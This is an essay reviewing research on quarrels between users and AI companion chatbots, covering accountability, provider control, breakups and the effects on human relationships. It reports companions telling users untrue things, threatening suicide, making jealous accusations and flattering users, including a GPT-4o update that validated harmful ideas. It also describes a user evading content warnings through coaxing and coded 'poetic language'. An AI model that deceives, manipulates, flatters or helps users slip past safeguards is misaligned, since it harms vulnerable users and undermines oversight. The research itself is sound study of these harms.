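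Admitting a mistake can still help. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people saw a social chatbot's error corrected by the same chatbot, an expert chatbot, or a web page. All three corrected the error equally well, but people rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more expert when it had corrected itself. People with a stronger social connection to the chatbot changed their beliefs more, but only when it made the correction itself. Long-term users may therefore be more easily won over by a companion that admits a mistake than Shih's participants were. This is good for the relationship, but risky if the companion "corrects" something it had right.

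People can also take an AI's objections seriously without liking the AI. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss a social issue with a chatbot and then with a person. Those whose chatbot opposed everything they said tended to trust it less but changed their opinions more than the others did. Those whose chatbot always agreed used more agreeable language with the person.

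The participants had no relationship with the chatbot to protect, whereas some of the users Lee and colleagues studied counted being "called out" by their companion as a milestone. Attachment may make people more willing to hear an objection, or people who dislike objections may choose companions that never raise any. An experiment could test this by having companions disagree with their long-term users about something minor, with the users' consent, and comparing the users' reactions with those of people who had just met the same persona.

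## Whether anyone can be held to account

Someone who is angry with a partner usually wants the trouble to stop, but also wants the partner to explain, apologise, or at least feel bad about it. Users have wanted the same response from AI companions, and philosophers have begun to ask whether the companion or anyone else can give it.

Much of this work starts from Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, which uses the term "reactive attitudes" for feelings such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show us. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book about the essay, quotes his example of someone treading on his hand. It may hurt just as much if the person did it by accident while trying to help him as if they did it out of contempt, but he would feel a resentment at the contempt that he wouldn't feel at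 the accident.

Strawson contrasted these feelings with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or avoid. This attitude leaves room for pity and some kinds of love, but not for resentment or forgiveness. This is why he said that we can fight someone we see this way but not quarrel with them. When we quarrel with someone, we demand that they answer for how they have treated us, and we don't make that demand of someone we are only trying to manage.

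We give up resentment for different reasons. If a man on a crowded bus hurts another passenger by accident, she may excuse him for that one act once she understands what happened. We exempt toddlers more generally, because a toddler's kick doesn't show the ill will that an adult's would. People also move between emotional involvement and detachment with the same person. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe someone in a torrid love affair who mostly feels affection, jealousy and resentment, but sometimes steps back because it all gets too much. Similarly, a user who treats an AI companion as a partner one day and as software the next isn't necessarily confused.

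### What eleven users said

Philosophers who write about anger at AI have mostly used invented cases, such as a self-driving car that causes an accident. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, published in October 2026, Adrienne de Ruiter of the University of Humanistic Studies in Utrecht instead asked people about their own companions. De Ruiter interviewed six Replika users and five ChatGPT users twice each, three to eight weeks apart. Eight had a romantic relationship with their companion and three had a friendship. Most were between 45 and 64, much older than the people Chen and Hiniker or Zhang and Xie spoke to.

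All eleven participants considered their companion important in their life, and some said they took part to share good experiences, so they may have played down their anger. They may have overreported guilt, because one interview question was whether they ever felt guilty towards the companion.

Forgiveness hardly came up, but Sabrina, who has a husband and a romantic partner on ChatGPT, said she was "more forgiving" when the companion forgot something, and had noticed that she didn't forgive her husband for the same thing. She thinks he forgets because he wasn't paying attention, whereas when the companion forgets, she knows that she has opened a new thread and the information isn't in its saved memory. De Ruiter argues that this isn't really forgiveness, because to forgive someone we have to still believe that they did wrong.

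Georgia, a care worker in her fifties, sometimes gets angry when her AI companion tells her things that aren't true. She then reminds herself that his "primary goal" is to strengthen the relationship, and gives him "a lot of leeway that I wouldn't give a human". She said that if she forgets what kind of thing he is, "that's my problem in some ways". If she said this about a husband who lied to her, a friend would probably be alarmed. Another woman, Adele, reacted more like a customer. When her companion pushed for something she didn't like, her view was "You're here to make me happy".

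In each of these cases, conflict led the user to treat the companion somewhat more as a thing. It had the opposite effect on Chloe, a married woman in her forties who had bonded with her companion over literature. The companion once said something disparaging that hurt her. She could have pressed a button to get a different reply, but she asked him whether he really saw her that way. "I feel I speak with someone there", she said.

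De Ruiter suggests that users find it harder to step back when the AI's words seem to express an attitude towards them. This fits Strawson's example of the hand. Forgetting and false statements have well-known technical explanations, so Sabrina and Georgia could treat them more like accidents, whereas Chloe's companion seemed to look down on her. This is at most a tendency, though, because several of Danisan's interviewees took forgetting personally.

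### Guilt towards the companion

Users also judged their own conduct. Lisa, a student in her twenties, thinks of ChatGPT as a friend but also has it summarise articles, which "makes me so guilty somehow" because it feels like giving orders. Her account limits her messages, so she doesn't use one to say thank you, and she feels bad about that too. She reminds herself that her friend won't feel bad, but then softened this to "really won't feel that bad". John, who works in IT, feels guilty when he is too sleepy in the evening to tell his companion about his day.

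Chloe's guilt was stronger. Her app didn't support erotic conversations at the time, but she coaxed her companion into one despite warnings about illicit content. The next morning she had "such a moral hangover" and told him, "I'm so sorry for pushing your boundaries". Later they developed a poetic language that didn't set off the warnings.

De Ruiter notes that Chloe found it difficult to separate what her AI partner wanted from what the app allowed. She seems to have attributed the boundaries first to one and then to the other. Her solution was to get around them more cleverly, which makes sense only if the app had set them and he was willing. If the boundaries had been his, this would have made things worse.

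Some philosophers would say that Chloe and Lisa were engaging with a fictional character, as people do when they cry over a novel. Others would say that their guilt was about themselves, because someone who is rude to a friendly machine may worry about what kind of person she is. De Ruiter thinks neither account fully fits, since Chloe apologised to the companion and Lisa worried about how it felt. This is reasonable, although an apology can also be part of make-believe, and eleven interviews aren't enough to tell which it was.

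The users thus often excused their companions from standards they applied to themselves. Lee and colleagues' survey found a similar tendency. Between two people, this would be a bad sign, because the same person would always be the one apologising. With a companion it may be accurate, if only the user can do wrong. But as de Ruiter points out, people who feel resentment want remorse, and as far as anyone knows, a companion that writes an apology doesn't feel remorse.

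### Lange's argument about control

Sabrina excused her companion's forgetting, reasoning "that's because OpenAI made you forget between threads". She had worked out who was responsible, but OpenAI wasn't in the conversation. Lange (2026) builds an argument on this absence in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*. He asks who controls the relationship, and from where, while other philosophers mostly ask whether an AI has the right properties for friendship or love.

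Friends and lovers expect commitment from each other, careful handling of what they confide, and a chance to make up after one wrongs the other. Lange thinks these expectations presuppose three conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Two friends | User and companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | What each party contributes comes from within the relationship, not from an outsider's specifications | Her upbringing shaped her, but what she says is her own | The provider specifies the companion's tone, limits and style |
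| Non-control | No outsider can alter at will how either party behaves in it | An employer or therapist can influence her, but she can resist | The provider can retrain the model or rewrite its instructions |
| Non-substitutability | No outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues | Nobody can put someone else in her place | The provider can put a new model behind the same name and chat history |

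Someone can be influenced and still be independent. A jazz musician improvises within a tradition, but the tradition doesn't govern her playing. An AI companion also improvises, and its provider can't predict each reply, but the provider sets the limits it works within and can change them. Those limits also apply to users who write their own personas.

Lange calls the provider's power over the companion "constitutive control". The provider determines how the companion tends to respond, can change this without its consent or resistance, and can end the companion. Outsiders sometimes hold one of these powers over a human partner, but he thinks no outsider ever holds them all.

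Non-substitutability fails because a relationship with an AI can continue after the model is replaced, as long as its record survives. A user may open the same chat under the same name and not know that the provider has changed the model, whereas a patient whose doctor retires knows that seeing the replacement means starting a new relationship.

Meeting these conditions isn't enough to make a relationship good, but Lange thinks even small talk with a barista meets them, because her manager can set her hours and uniform but not how she engages with customers. Some employers do script friendliness, though, and a barista who has to ask everyone about their weekend is partly following the company's specifications. She can still roll her eyes or resign. The conditions can probably be met to different degrees, with AI companions meeting them least.

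A provider has unilateral relationship revision power when it can, on its own, rewrite how the companion interacts, and does so from outside the interaction, where the user can't hold it to account. Luka used this power on Replika. Lange also mentions Character.AI, which tightened its filters in 2023 and 2024 until some characters became evasive, and OpenAI, which made GPT-4o more flattering in an April 2025 update and reversed the update within days.

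### Why the design might be wrong

Lange objects when a company can rewrite a product overnight and also designs it in a way that leads users to expect from it what they would expect from a partner. The power to rewrite it isn't wrong in itself, since the maker of a calculator app has that power too. His argument has two steps, and he illustrates both with the example of a financial adviser.

People who deliberately get others to rely on them take on obligations. An adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust has obligations to that client even if she never formally promised anything. If she was following her firm's playbook of personalised scripts and follow-up calls, the firm has obligations too.

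For the second step, suppose the firm compensates its clients fairly, gives notice of changes and keeps every contract. It still encourages clients to depend on one adviser personally, while keeping the right to reassign her at any time. Lange thinks something is still wrong, because the firm keeps creating expectations that its structure can't support. He calls such a design pro tanto wrong, meaning there is a weighty moral reason against it that other reasons could outweigh. An AI companion that greatly helped very lonely people might therefore be justified overall, but its provider would still owe them something.

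The second step is harder to accept because it implies that a provider does wrong even if it never makes a harmful change and every user stays happy. Anyone who thinks a wrong needs a victim will resist this. But the mere possibility of a change can worry users. The 18-year-old on DeepSeek had come to see every update as a threat to the bond.

Lange describes three consequences of the provider's power. One is normative hollowing, in which the interaction elicits commitment but nobody inside it takes on the obligations. If a friend checks in on you through your divorce and then deliberately ignores you for a month, you can complain, because her care committed her to something. The companion running on Claude who promised to love his user forever hadn't committed himself to anything, and Anthropic, which trained the model, had made her no such promise.

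Displaced vulnerability means that the user makes herself vulnerable to a party that isn't answerable to her within the interaction. Someone who tells a friend about her depression can confront the friend for misusing what she said. The friend also sees her distress and has probably confided in her too. None of this is true of a user and the people who set the rules for her AI companion, even if they can read her messages.

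The last consequence is structural irreconcilability. The interaction leads users to expect that they can reconcile after a wrong, but nobody in it can acknowledge the provider's change or answer for it. Lange adds that even reversing an update isn't reconciliation, since it is another product decision. He may be right that "reconciliation" is the wrong word, but Travis Butterworth was overjoyed to get Lily Rose back, and some users may want their partner back more than they want an apology.

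All three consequences are clearest when the provider has changed something. They explain less about quarrels in which nothing had changed, such as the one over a bare "Goodnight", although the companion wasn't independent there either.

### Why knowing who is responsible isn't enough

In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano hides beneath Roxane's balcony and feeds Christian the words to woo her with. The words win her over, and she thinks they are Christian's. Lange asks what would change if she knew they were Cyrano's.

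Even if Roxane knew the truth, she couldn't hold Christian to the words, because they weren't his. She also couldn't hold Cyrano to them by talking to Christian, because she wouldn't be addressing Cyrano. She would know that Cyrano was responsible, but she couldn't confront him as her lover, because he isn't the man she has the relationship with.

Users can write to the company behind their AI partner, as the woman who lost her chat on DeepSeek did, or protest in public. Regulators and courts can also hold the company to account, as Luka's fine in Italy shows. But users can't confront the company as the partner who hurt them, because it was never their partner, and a support agent couldn't truthfully apologise for having been cold to them.

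Roxane is also better off than most users of AI companions. Christian agreed to the trick, so she could blame him for that, and Cyrano loved her and meant what he wrote. An AI companion hasn't agreed to anything, and most of the provider's staff have never heard of the user.

### Replies to the argument

Lange argues that users expect commitment from an AI because of its design, which includes memory, personal address and steady sympathy. In Lange's view, this design is meant to stop users' knowledge that they are talking to an AI from governing how they engage with it. Lange is answering the objection that this knowledge makes it unreasonable for users to expect commitment.

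The interviews with Replika and ChatGPT users partly support both sides. Chloe said "I know it's an algorithm" and still asked her companion whether he meant what he had said. Sabrina had adjusted her expectations to what she knew about ChatGPT's memory, and she took its lapses calmly. Knowing how the system works seems to protect people from disappointments they can see coming, but not from an unannounced update.

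Providers can also point to their terms of service. Lange replies that a contract between a seller and a customer doesn't cancel what the user's daily experience leads her to expect. In the same way, a financial adviser who has encouraged a client's trust for months can't undo that with a clause denying any special duty to the client.

A warning from the companion himself would be harder to dismiss. The Claude companion did tell his user that the company could retrain him whenever it liked, which is roughly what a contract would include, but he had already promised to love her forever. If he had told her this in the first week and made no promises, she would have had much less to complain about.

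A nanny, too, has an employer outside her relationship with the child. Parents can set her duties and schedule, ask her to be stricter about bedtimes, and dismiss her. Lange answers that they can't rewrite her temperament. To get a different one, they have to hire someone else, and the child will notice.

Novelists control their characters completely, and readers get attached to them. Lange accepts that the control is the same but says the products differ in what they encourage. A novel doesn't reply to its reader, remember her divorce, or lead her to expect a question about it next week. People also depend on office software, but when it fails they are disappointed but not wronged.

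This answer works less well for general chatbots, whose providers mostly didn't set out to create partners. Lange applies a weaker version of the argument to them. If a provider can foresee such relationships and lets them continue, it must either design the system to disengage or accept the obligations that come with them. He notes that providers have publicly acknowledged this kind of use, so they can hardly claim they didn't foresee it. However, disengaging can hurt users. The companion on DeepSeek did roughly what Lange recommends when it spent days telling an 18-year-old to love someone in the real world, and she found it very painful.

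### A companion with no provider

According to Lange, the argument doesn't apply to a companion that runs on the user's own computer if the user controls how it works, because no outsider can revise it. This is right as far as updates go.

But a user who runs the model by herself still has nobody to hold to account. If the companion insults her, the company that trained the model may not know that she exists. She wrote the persona herself, and she can delete the insult or the companion. One of the partners now has the power to revise the relationship. A marriage in which the husband could edit his wife's character would be horrifying, even if no outsider could edit it.

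The three conditions don't rule this out, because they concern only outsiders. Lange presents them as necessary but not sufficient, so he isn't contradicting himself. Still, the provider's power explains why people feel betrayed after an update better than it explains why nobody is held to account for an insult.

### Whether people answer for themselves

Lange's comparison may also be too flattering to people. The two friends in his examples confront each other, explain themselves and apologise. Human partners often disappear without a word or refuse to discuss what they did, and some are too frightening to confront.

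Lange answers that reconciliation between people fails "as a choice", because the friend who refuses to apologise could have done so. This may not console the person waiting for the apology, but she learns something about him from his silence and can reasonably resent it, and he may still ring her in ten years. An AI companion can apologise for an update within seconds, but she learns almost nothing from its apology.

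Human partners can also act under someone else's direction. Suppose a woman learns that her boyfriend of five years was an undercover police officer, whose superiors approved his name and life story and ordered him to disappear when the operation ended. His case is much closer to an AI companion's than the nanny's is, because an institution partly invented the man she loved and then withdrew him. But he also decided every day to continue the relationship, and she could take him to court or ask him in person whether any of it was real.

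People answer for themselves less reliably than the argument implies, and some are hardly more helpful in a quarrel than an AI companion. But even the undercover officer could give an honest account if he chose to.

### Whether it makes sense to blame the companion

Several philosophers think a user would be mistaken to blame the companion, even if nobody else is in the conversation. De Ruiter reports Fabio Tollon's view that we are justified in taking an objective attitude to AI systems because, like small children, they meet the conditions for exemption from blame. *Find the Gap* emphasises that AI systems neither feel moral emotions nor respond to those of others. A person who feels ashamed when someone is angry with him may do better next time, whereas a user's anger can change what a companion writes next only by giving the model more text to work from.

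*Robots and reactive attitudes* (Antill, 2024) argues that it could be appropriate to hold attitudes like love towards an AI even if it isn't conscious, provided it functions in a sophisticated enough way. De Ruiter summarises Antill's criterion as whether the AI has principles that align its values, beliefs, goals and behaviour.

Few companion characters would do well on this test, because a persona that its user can rewrite in a minute doesn't keep its principles for long. The model may be a better candidate, since it shows many of the same tendencies with everyone. But in that case, the woman who quarrelled with her companion on Claude should have been angry with Claude, which other people use for unrelated work, and not with the boyfriend character it played.

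Her anger wasn't necessarily confused anger at the company either. *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023) doubts that we are reacting only to the designers when a machine makes us angry, and doubts even more that emotions towards the machine itself are irrational.

Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility means. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that some writers ask whether an AI could deserve punishment, while others mean an obligation to explain and justify conduct. An AI might be entirely unsuitable for punishment and still be able to give some kind of account of its conduct.

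In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Daniel Tigard argues that if neither a machine nor any human is a fitting target of blame, it is a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame. He also thinks that some machines may bear some kinds of responsibility. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), he proposes that certain devices should recognise when users demand an answer and give one. If an elderly woman asks her robotic assistant why the lights have dimmed, it could tell her that she sleeps better when they dim at 19:00. She would then understand what had happened, though answering her wouldn't make the robot a moral agent.

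The idea would suit companions well. After an update, a user could ask "why are you so cold?" and learn that the provider had tightened its rules on sexual content the day before. The provider would have to include a record of its changes in the text the model works from. The user would then know that the coldness wasn't a rejection and where to complain, though she wouldn't get an apology from whoever made the decision.

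Tigard acknowledges that answerable devices might also be better at deceiving people. A companion's provider would have an obvious motive to supply a soothing answer, such as that the companion had been feeling tired, and the user could not easily check it.

### What Lange asks of providers

Lange proposes three design principles, which he says can only partly make up for the missing accountability. They would reduce the user's reasons to quarrel without giving her someone to quarrel with.

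The first principle is commitment calibration. According to Lange, a companion shouldn't tell its user "I'll always be here for you" unless the provider is prepared to honour the expectation this creates. This seems the easiest principle to adopt, since it doesn't require keeping an old model running. It could have prevented the argument on Claude, which began with a promise nobody could keep. Some users would find such a companion less romantic, but it could still be affectionate without making promises about the future.

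The second principle would separate the provider's commercial interests from its power to revise companions, much as financial rules try to keep advisers from acting on conflicts of interest. Lange suggests independent review of updates that affect established relationships, compulsory notice periods, and limits on making money from what users confide. A reviewer could ask whether a company has made its companions needier to sell subscriptions, a question the company's own staff may find hard to raise.

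The third is continuity assurance. A provider that can't guarantee continuity should either avoid implying it or help users through changes by offering exportable records, support when a service closes, and advance notice of changes to the AI's personality, with time to opt out. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend several similar measures based on evidence of users' grief, but Lange thinks providers owe such measures even to users who never grieve.

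Notice periods could sometimes harm the people they are meant to protect. The flattering version of GPT-4o also validated harmful ideas, and a strict 30-day notice rule would have kept it in use for another month. An exception for urgent repairs would solve this, but every provider would be tempted to call its changes urgent, so independent reviewers would have to decide which changes qualify. Those reviewers might have stopped the flattering update before its release.

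## What happens to users after the conflict

The 20-year-old woman on Maoxiang who wondered whether her companion was "still himself" after an update never found out. She stopped talking to him for a while, then went back. She told Chen and Hiniker that "it feels like taking drugs" and that she couldn't stay broken up "for even a few days", because she had nobody to share things with when she came across something fun or good to eat.

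Her companion had done nothing to win her back, and her doubts about him were as reasonable as before. Two people can get back together only if both want to, and the one who was left may have met someone else by then. A user can end a breakup with an AI companion by opening the app, which makes it easy to go back without settling whatever went wrong.

### Leaving and going back

Of the seven people in the study who had been through a breakup, five went back. Even in a random sample, five of seven would be compatible with a true return rate of about 30% to 96%. The study probably overstates the rate, since it recruited partly through companion communities.

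A 20-year-old transgender man tried to leave Kindroid because of a conflict with his friends, not with his AI companions. His friends, who are artists, had criticised him for using AI, and he felt ashamed. But he was lonely without a boyfriend and missed how the companions' faces moved when they talked, so he went back. "I was like, oh god, I need to get back on Kindroid", he said. His family, unlike his friends, tells him to use Kindroid when he has an autistic meltdown, and he says about 20 minutes with his companions usually ends it. He also sees a therapist twice a week.

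The woman who had put her phone in a drawer to get away from her Replika companion left more gradually. She turned the romance into a friendship and later ended that too, because it "always lacked that depth". Her companion could discuss a film with her only by searching the web for things to say. She stayed away for several years despite the companion's farewell.

She left after her exam, in the summer before she started college, where she made many good friends. The other two had less of a social life to turn to. The same pattern appears elsewhere in the study. A 20-year-old woman started seeing a companion on Character.AI after breaking up with a human boyfriend, and deleted the app about two months later, when she was spending more time with friends. A 24-year-old man returned to his companions after about a year away because he was lonely. He thought he would need them less if he had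 a partner or a busier social life.

These recollections suggest that whether a breakup lasts depends more on the rest of the user's life than on how bad the last quarrel was. They can't show that friends keep people from going back, because someone who is already feeling better will find it easier both to make friends and to give up a companion.

Quarrels also explain fewer breakups than one might expect. Chen and Hiniker give three kinds of reasons for the breakups: the companion lost its continuity, the user's needs changed, or an AI turned out not to be enough. Updates and lost memories did cause conflicts, but one 18-year-old man drifted away after his exams without any quarrel. The woman whose companion threatened suicide is the clearest case of a user who left because of how the companion treated her.

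By the time of the study, six of the sixteen relationships had ended, although only two people had broken up and stayed away. At least four of the six users must have gone back and left again, or let the relationship end without what they would call a breakup. Human relationships can fade too, but one partner usually notices and asks about it, whereas an AI companion may send notifications that the user can turn off.

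The News International's *Can you really fall in love with an AI?* (2026) reports that breakup patterns closely mirrored human ones in another set of interviews, with 17 people. These are apparently the interviews on privacy by Ma, He and colleagues. The resemblance can only be on the user's side, because an abandoned AI companion does not grieve or refuse to take the user back, as a human partner might.

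Many users stay after a conflict, and staying can take a lot of work. For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 users of an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul. The users liked that it was always available and that nobody judged them, but the women had to do continual "repair work" to keep the relationship going. Human couples often divide this work unfairly too. But a woman who is tired of always making the first move can stop and see whether her human boyfriend makes one, while she would learn nothing about an AI companion by doing the same.

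Emotional dependence may explain why people go back to a companion after a conflict. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius et al., 2024) examined the mental health harms of this kind of dependence on Replika. The woman on Maoxiang missed her companion but also compared him to a drug, and the Character.AI user with the jealous companion called her relationship "an addiction that keeps me coming back". Going back is therefore poor evidence that a user has forgiven the companion or that they have repaired the relationship.

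### What users learned about anger

Some interviewees said they had become better at handling conflict with people. The 20-year-old who started using Character.AI after a breakup used to keep her anger to herself until she exploded at her boyfriend, who "wouldn't know, like, what the hell is going on". She learned from the companion to speak up as soon as she was upset.

The woman whose companion was jealous of her boyfriend grew up in a family where people lashed out and never resolved anything. Her companion would ask how she felt and suggest that she pause and breathe before acting. She says she is now less likely to lash out, and calmer when other people do. A 24-year-old man thought his ChatGPT companion had made him "a better boyfriend for the future". His last girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone, and he was confused at first when the companion encouraged him to have a life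 of his own.

Users learned these lessons in conversations where the companion listened patiently, not in quarrels with it, and then applied them to quarrels with people. The study covers the effects of the relationship as a whole, and its findings are closer to effects of having somewhere calm to talk than to effects of conflict.

The woman who left the companion from the book learned the lesson that most clearly came from a conflict. She said that he had helped her understand what to look for in someone she might date, and that she would be more careful to avoid possessive men. Learning this from a human boyfriend might have hurt her much more, though the companion's threat did leave her afraid to try another AI relationship. She also learned something less useful from him. He was a multimillionaire with a sports car and a mansion, and for a while she thought it might be easy to find a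 man like that.

These accounts all come from the users themselves. Nobody asked their boyfriends and relatives whether the users had really become easier to argue with. Practising with a companion also leaves out much of what makes arguing with a person hard, because the user can take an hour to reply and the companion has no grievances of its own for the user to listen to.

PsyPost's *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* describes a three-level exercise in which therapists had men practise facing rejection. The men first received a friendly greeting from an AI called Marie, then practised talking about their values, feelings and past relationships, and finally talked to an AI that was clearly not interested in them romantically. Their loneliness and distress fell over three months. The rejection may have contributed to this, but the men had also practised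 opening up, and therapists were involved in the exercise. The men also knew that the rejection came from a training program, whereas the 18-year-old whose DeepSeek companion turned her down was in love with him.

### What users came to expect of people

Other interviewees found people harder to put up with. The 22-year-old man whose ChatGPT companion kept losing context said the relationship had taught him that he wanted someone who could comfort him, which his mother couldn't do. He also realised he wanted a partner to be "a little more obedient". He had created his companion himself, and she accepted him unconditionally. He knew it was unrealistic to expect this from a person, but couldn't help wishing for it.

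A 19-year-old man with a companion on Grok treated Grok as "the perfect model" and people as imperfect ones. He said the comparison helped him quickly see when someone wasn't the kind of person he wanted. He would also tell his companion what kind of conversation they were about to have, and she would agree to it. Someone used to this may well find an ordinary girlfriend difficult.

The woman who had become calmer when others lashed out also found it harder to comfort people. After months of having her own feelings validated, she felt less able to validate someone else's. Her companion had coached her in self-control, which is mostly what staying calm in an argument requires. But their conversations were nearly always about her feelings, so they gave her little practice in paying attention to another person's, as she would need to do to comfort them.

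The woman on BIMOBIMO, whose companion picked quarrels with her, now goes to him first for support and is less interested in talking to her boyfriend. "He's probably the biggest victim of that", she said, though she didn't think it was a big problem. After having something close to an ideal relationship with her companion, the woman on Maoxiang thought she could accept a marriage arranged by her family, even without love, as long as it didn't hurt her.

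Her conclusion doesn't seem typical. PsyPost's *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* reports on a survey of 503 Chinese participants that linked virtual romance to a weaker intention to marry in some ways and a stronger one in others. Participants more immersed in their virtual relationships were also more likely to endorse traditional marriage norms, perhaps because romantic games often follow traditional stories.

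The 23-year-old woman with the companion on Claude said that her standards had risen slightly, but that anyone who keeps seeing people as well as the AI gets a clearer sense of what people can do.

### Why the effects go in both directions

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these opposite results. The researchers interviewed 30 people for more than 62 hours in total. All were from a Chinese-language community and in ongoing romantic relationships with an AI. They argue that an AI companion creates hardly any friction and therefore intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. A user who is recovering may recover faster, while one who is withdrawing from people may withdraw further.

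The idea that a companion amplifies what was already in a person's life fits the contrast between the student who treated her Replika companion as "a trial run" for college and the man who judged people against Grok. But it fits almost any pair of cases, because after the fact one can always find something earlier that the companion might have amplified. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure people's emotional state before they start using a companion, use it to predict who will do well, and then check whether the predictions were right.

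Pang and colleagues suggest that designers add "relational friction". A companion that sometimes disagreed, or asked for some consideration in return, might keep its user in practice for dealing with people. However, the companions that blocked their users or accused them of cheating already caused a lot of friction, and the woman on BIMOBIMO says it only used up her message allowance. Friction probably teaches users something only if they can resolve it in a way that would also work with a person.

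*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), which combines Reddit posts with 18 interviews, also reports mixed effects, in a different group of people. The interviewees got validation from their companions and a chance to rehearse social situations, but they also risked relying on them too much and withdrawing from others. In the Reddit posts, companion users expressed more grief, wrote more about relationships, and used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* covers online comments by Replika users, some of whom had also pulled back from friends.

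Surveys of couples are consistent with this but can't establish cause. The survey of young Americans by Willoughby and colleagues linked having an AI romance alongside a human one to less stability and poorer communication in the human relationship, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*. Most of those who regularly had romantic chats with an AI hadn't fully disclosed this to their partner. Hakala (2026), in *The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction*, also found that AI companion users had less stable relationships, but found no direct link between companion use and lower satisfaction. Hakala also worked on the Willoughby survey, so the two studies may share respondents.

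The title of Hakala's thesis describes AI companions as eroding stability, but instability could also lead people to use companions. The woman with the jealous companion turned to it when her boyfriend wanted to break up with her. In a survey, she would count as a companion user in an unstable relationship, even though the instability came before the companion.

### When the companion takes the user's side

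The woman on BIMOBIMO once disagreed with her parents, who didn't support her going to a concert. Her companion told her that they might not understand how precious that kind of fulfilment was to her, and promised to support whatever she wanted. A friend might have said the same, but might also have raised practical concerns, such as how she would get home.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports experiments on how AI that flatters users and agrees with them affects quarrels between people. According to Chen and Hiniker's summary, a single interaction with a flattering AI made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a dispute with another person.

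Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five preregistered studies, meaning that they committed to an analysis plan in advance, with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. One study lasted three weeks and used a sample that matched the American population. The flattering AI immediately gave participants emotional support and affirmed their worth, but over time, dealing with other people felt more effortful and less satisfying.

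This makes it more believable that the interviewees were right about themselves. The man who compared people with Grok and the woman who found it harder to comfort others might have changed for other reasons, such as getting older or a bad year at university. In an experiment, participants are randomly assigned to the flattering AI, so such reasons should affect both groups about equally.

But the AI is a bystander to the quarrels in these experiments, whereas in a quarrel with a companion it is the other party, and a flattering one will usually give way. Someone who wins every argument with a companion could plausibly come to expect people to back down too, like the man who wanted a more obedient partner. Or users may not carry that expectation over to people, just as most adults who always beat a computer at chess on the easy setting don't expect to beat human opponents as easily. Cheng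 and colleagues' result doesn't show which happens, because it concerns what people do about a dispute with someone else after the AI has agreed with them.

Companions also don't always flatter. A companion that sends jealous messages demanding to know why its user has a boyfriend isn't taking her side, so users of the companions that cause the most conflict may not experience the effects of flattery.

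### Experiments on using AI and giving it up

A woman who has just had a row with her boyfriend can tell her AI companion about it or ring a friend. Fortune (2026) describes a month-long experiment relevant to this choice. One group typed personal stories in conversations with chatbots and, on average, enjoyed their task more than the control group enjoyed its own. But by the end of the month, they had grown lonelier and less satisfied with their lives compared with the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

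Louis Fréget, one of the three researchers, suspects that a conversation with an AI may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving the person less inclined to go out or call somebody. This would explain the result well, but it is a guess. The simplest alternative is that the chats took up time and satisfied people's wish to talk, as they did for the woman who said she had "got my socialization for the day" after a chat with her companion.

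*AI companions reduce loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Both results could be right if chatting makes people feel less alone that evening but leads them to see fewer people over a month.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The effect on loneliness was small (β = −0.10, which usually means a tenth of a standard deviation), and it was no smaller two weeks after they had started using AI again (β = −0.16). Some participants wrote that they had asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to the AI.

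This finding may not apply to the interviewees who felt lonely without their companions and went back, because 84% of Zhao and colleagues' participants used AI mostly for productivity. They went without a tool for two weeks, and asking a colleague for help instead brought them some company, whereas the man on Kindroid lost his boyfriends. His loneliness might have eased if he had stayed away longer, or he might have had nobody to ask. Finding out would require a similar experiment with people who love their companions, but it would be hard to justify ordering someone to give up a companion who reminds her to take her medication.

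Researchers can more easily get new people to start using AI companions than get existing users to stop. *Love, Actually?* (2026), a randomised experiment by Jiang and colleagues, examines how AI companions affect real-life romantic relationships. Such a trial can separate the effects of using a companion from the troubles that lead people to try one, which the surveys of couples can't do. But it doesn't isolate the effects of conflict, because users who quarrel with their companions may differ from those who don't, for instance by being more attached to their companions.

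The effects of a conflict may depend a good deal on how attached the user is to the companion. Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* examines whether a companion's social effects run through anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in it. If they do, people who take a quarrel personally may also be the ones whose human relationships change most. In that case, an experiment that gives people a new chatbot for a few weeks will underestimate the effects on someone who has been in love with theirs for a year.

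Every participant in Shih's experiment had a quarrel, so there was no group without one for comparison. To measure the effect of a quarrel, a researcher would have to randomly assign participants to a companion that starts one or a companion that doesn't, then compare how the two groups handle their next disagreement with a person.

### How much evidence there is for each effect

The number of users who report each effect varies greatly. The last column shows whether the evidence links the effect to a conflict with a companion.

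| Effect | Evidence | Caused by a conflict with the companion? |
|---|---|---|
| Less contact with people, or less interest in them | Several separate samples, including the month-long experiment in Fortune | No sign of it |
| People feel like more effort | Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, and remarks by a few interviewees | No, by flattery |
| Less willing to repair a dispute with a person | Experiments by Cheng and colleagues | No, by flattery |
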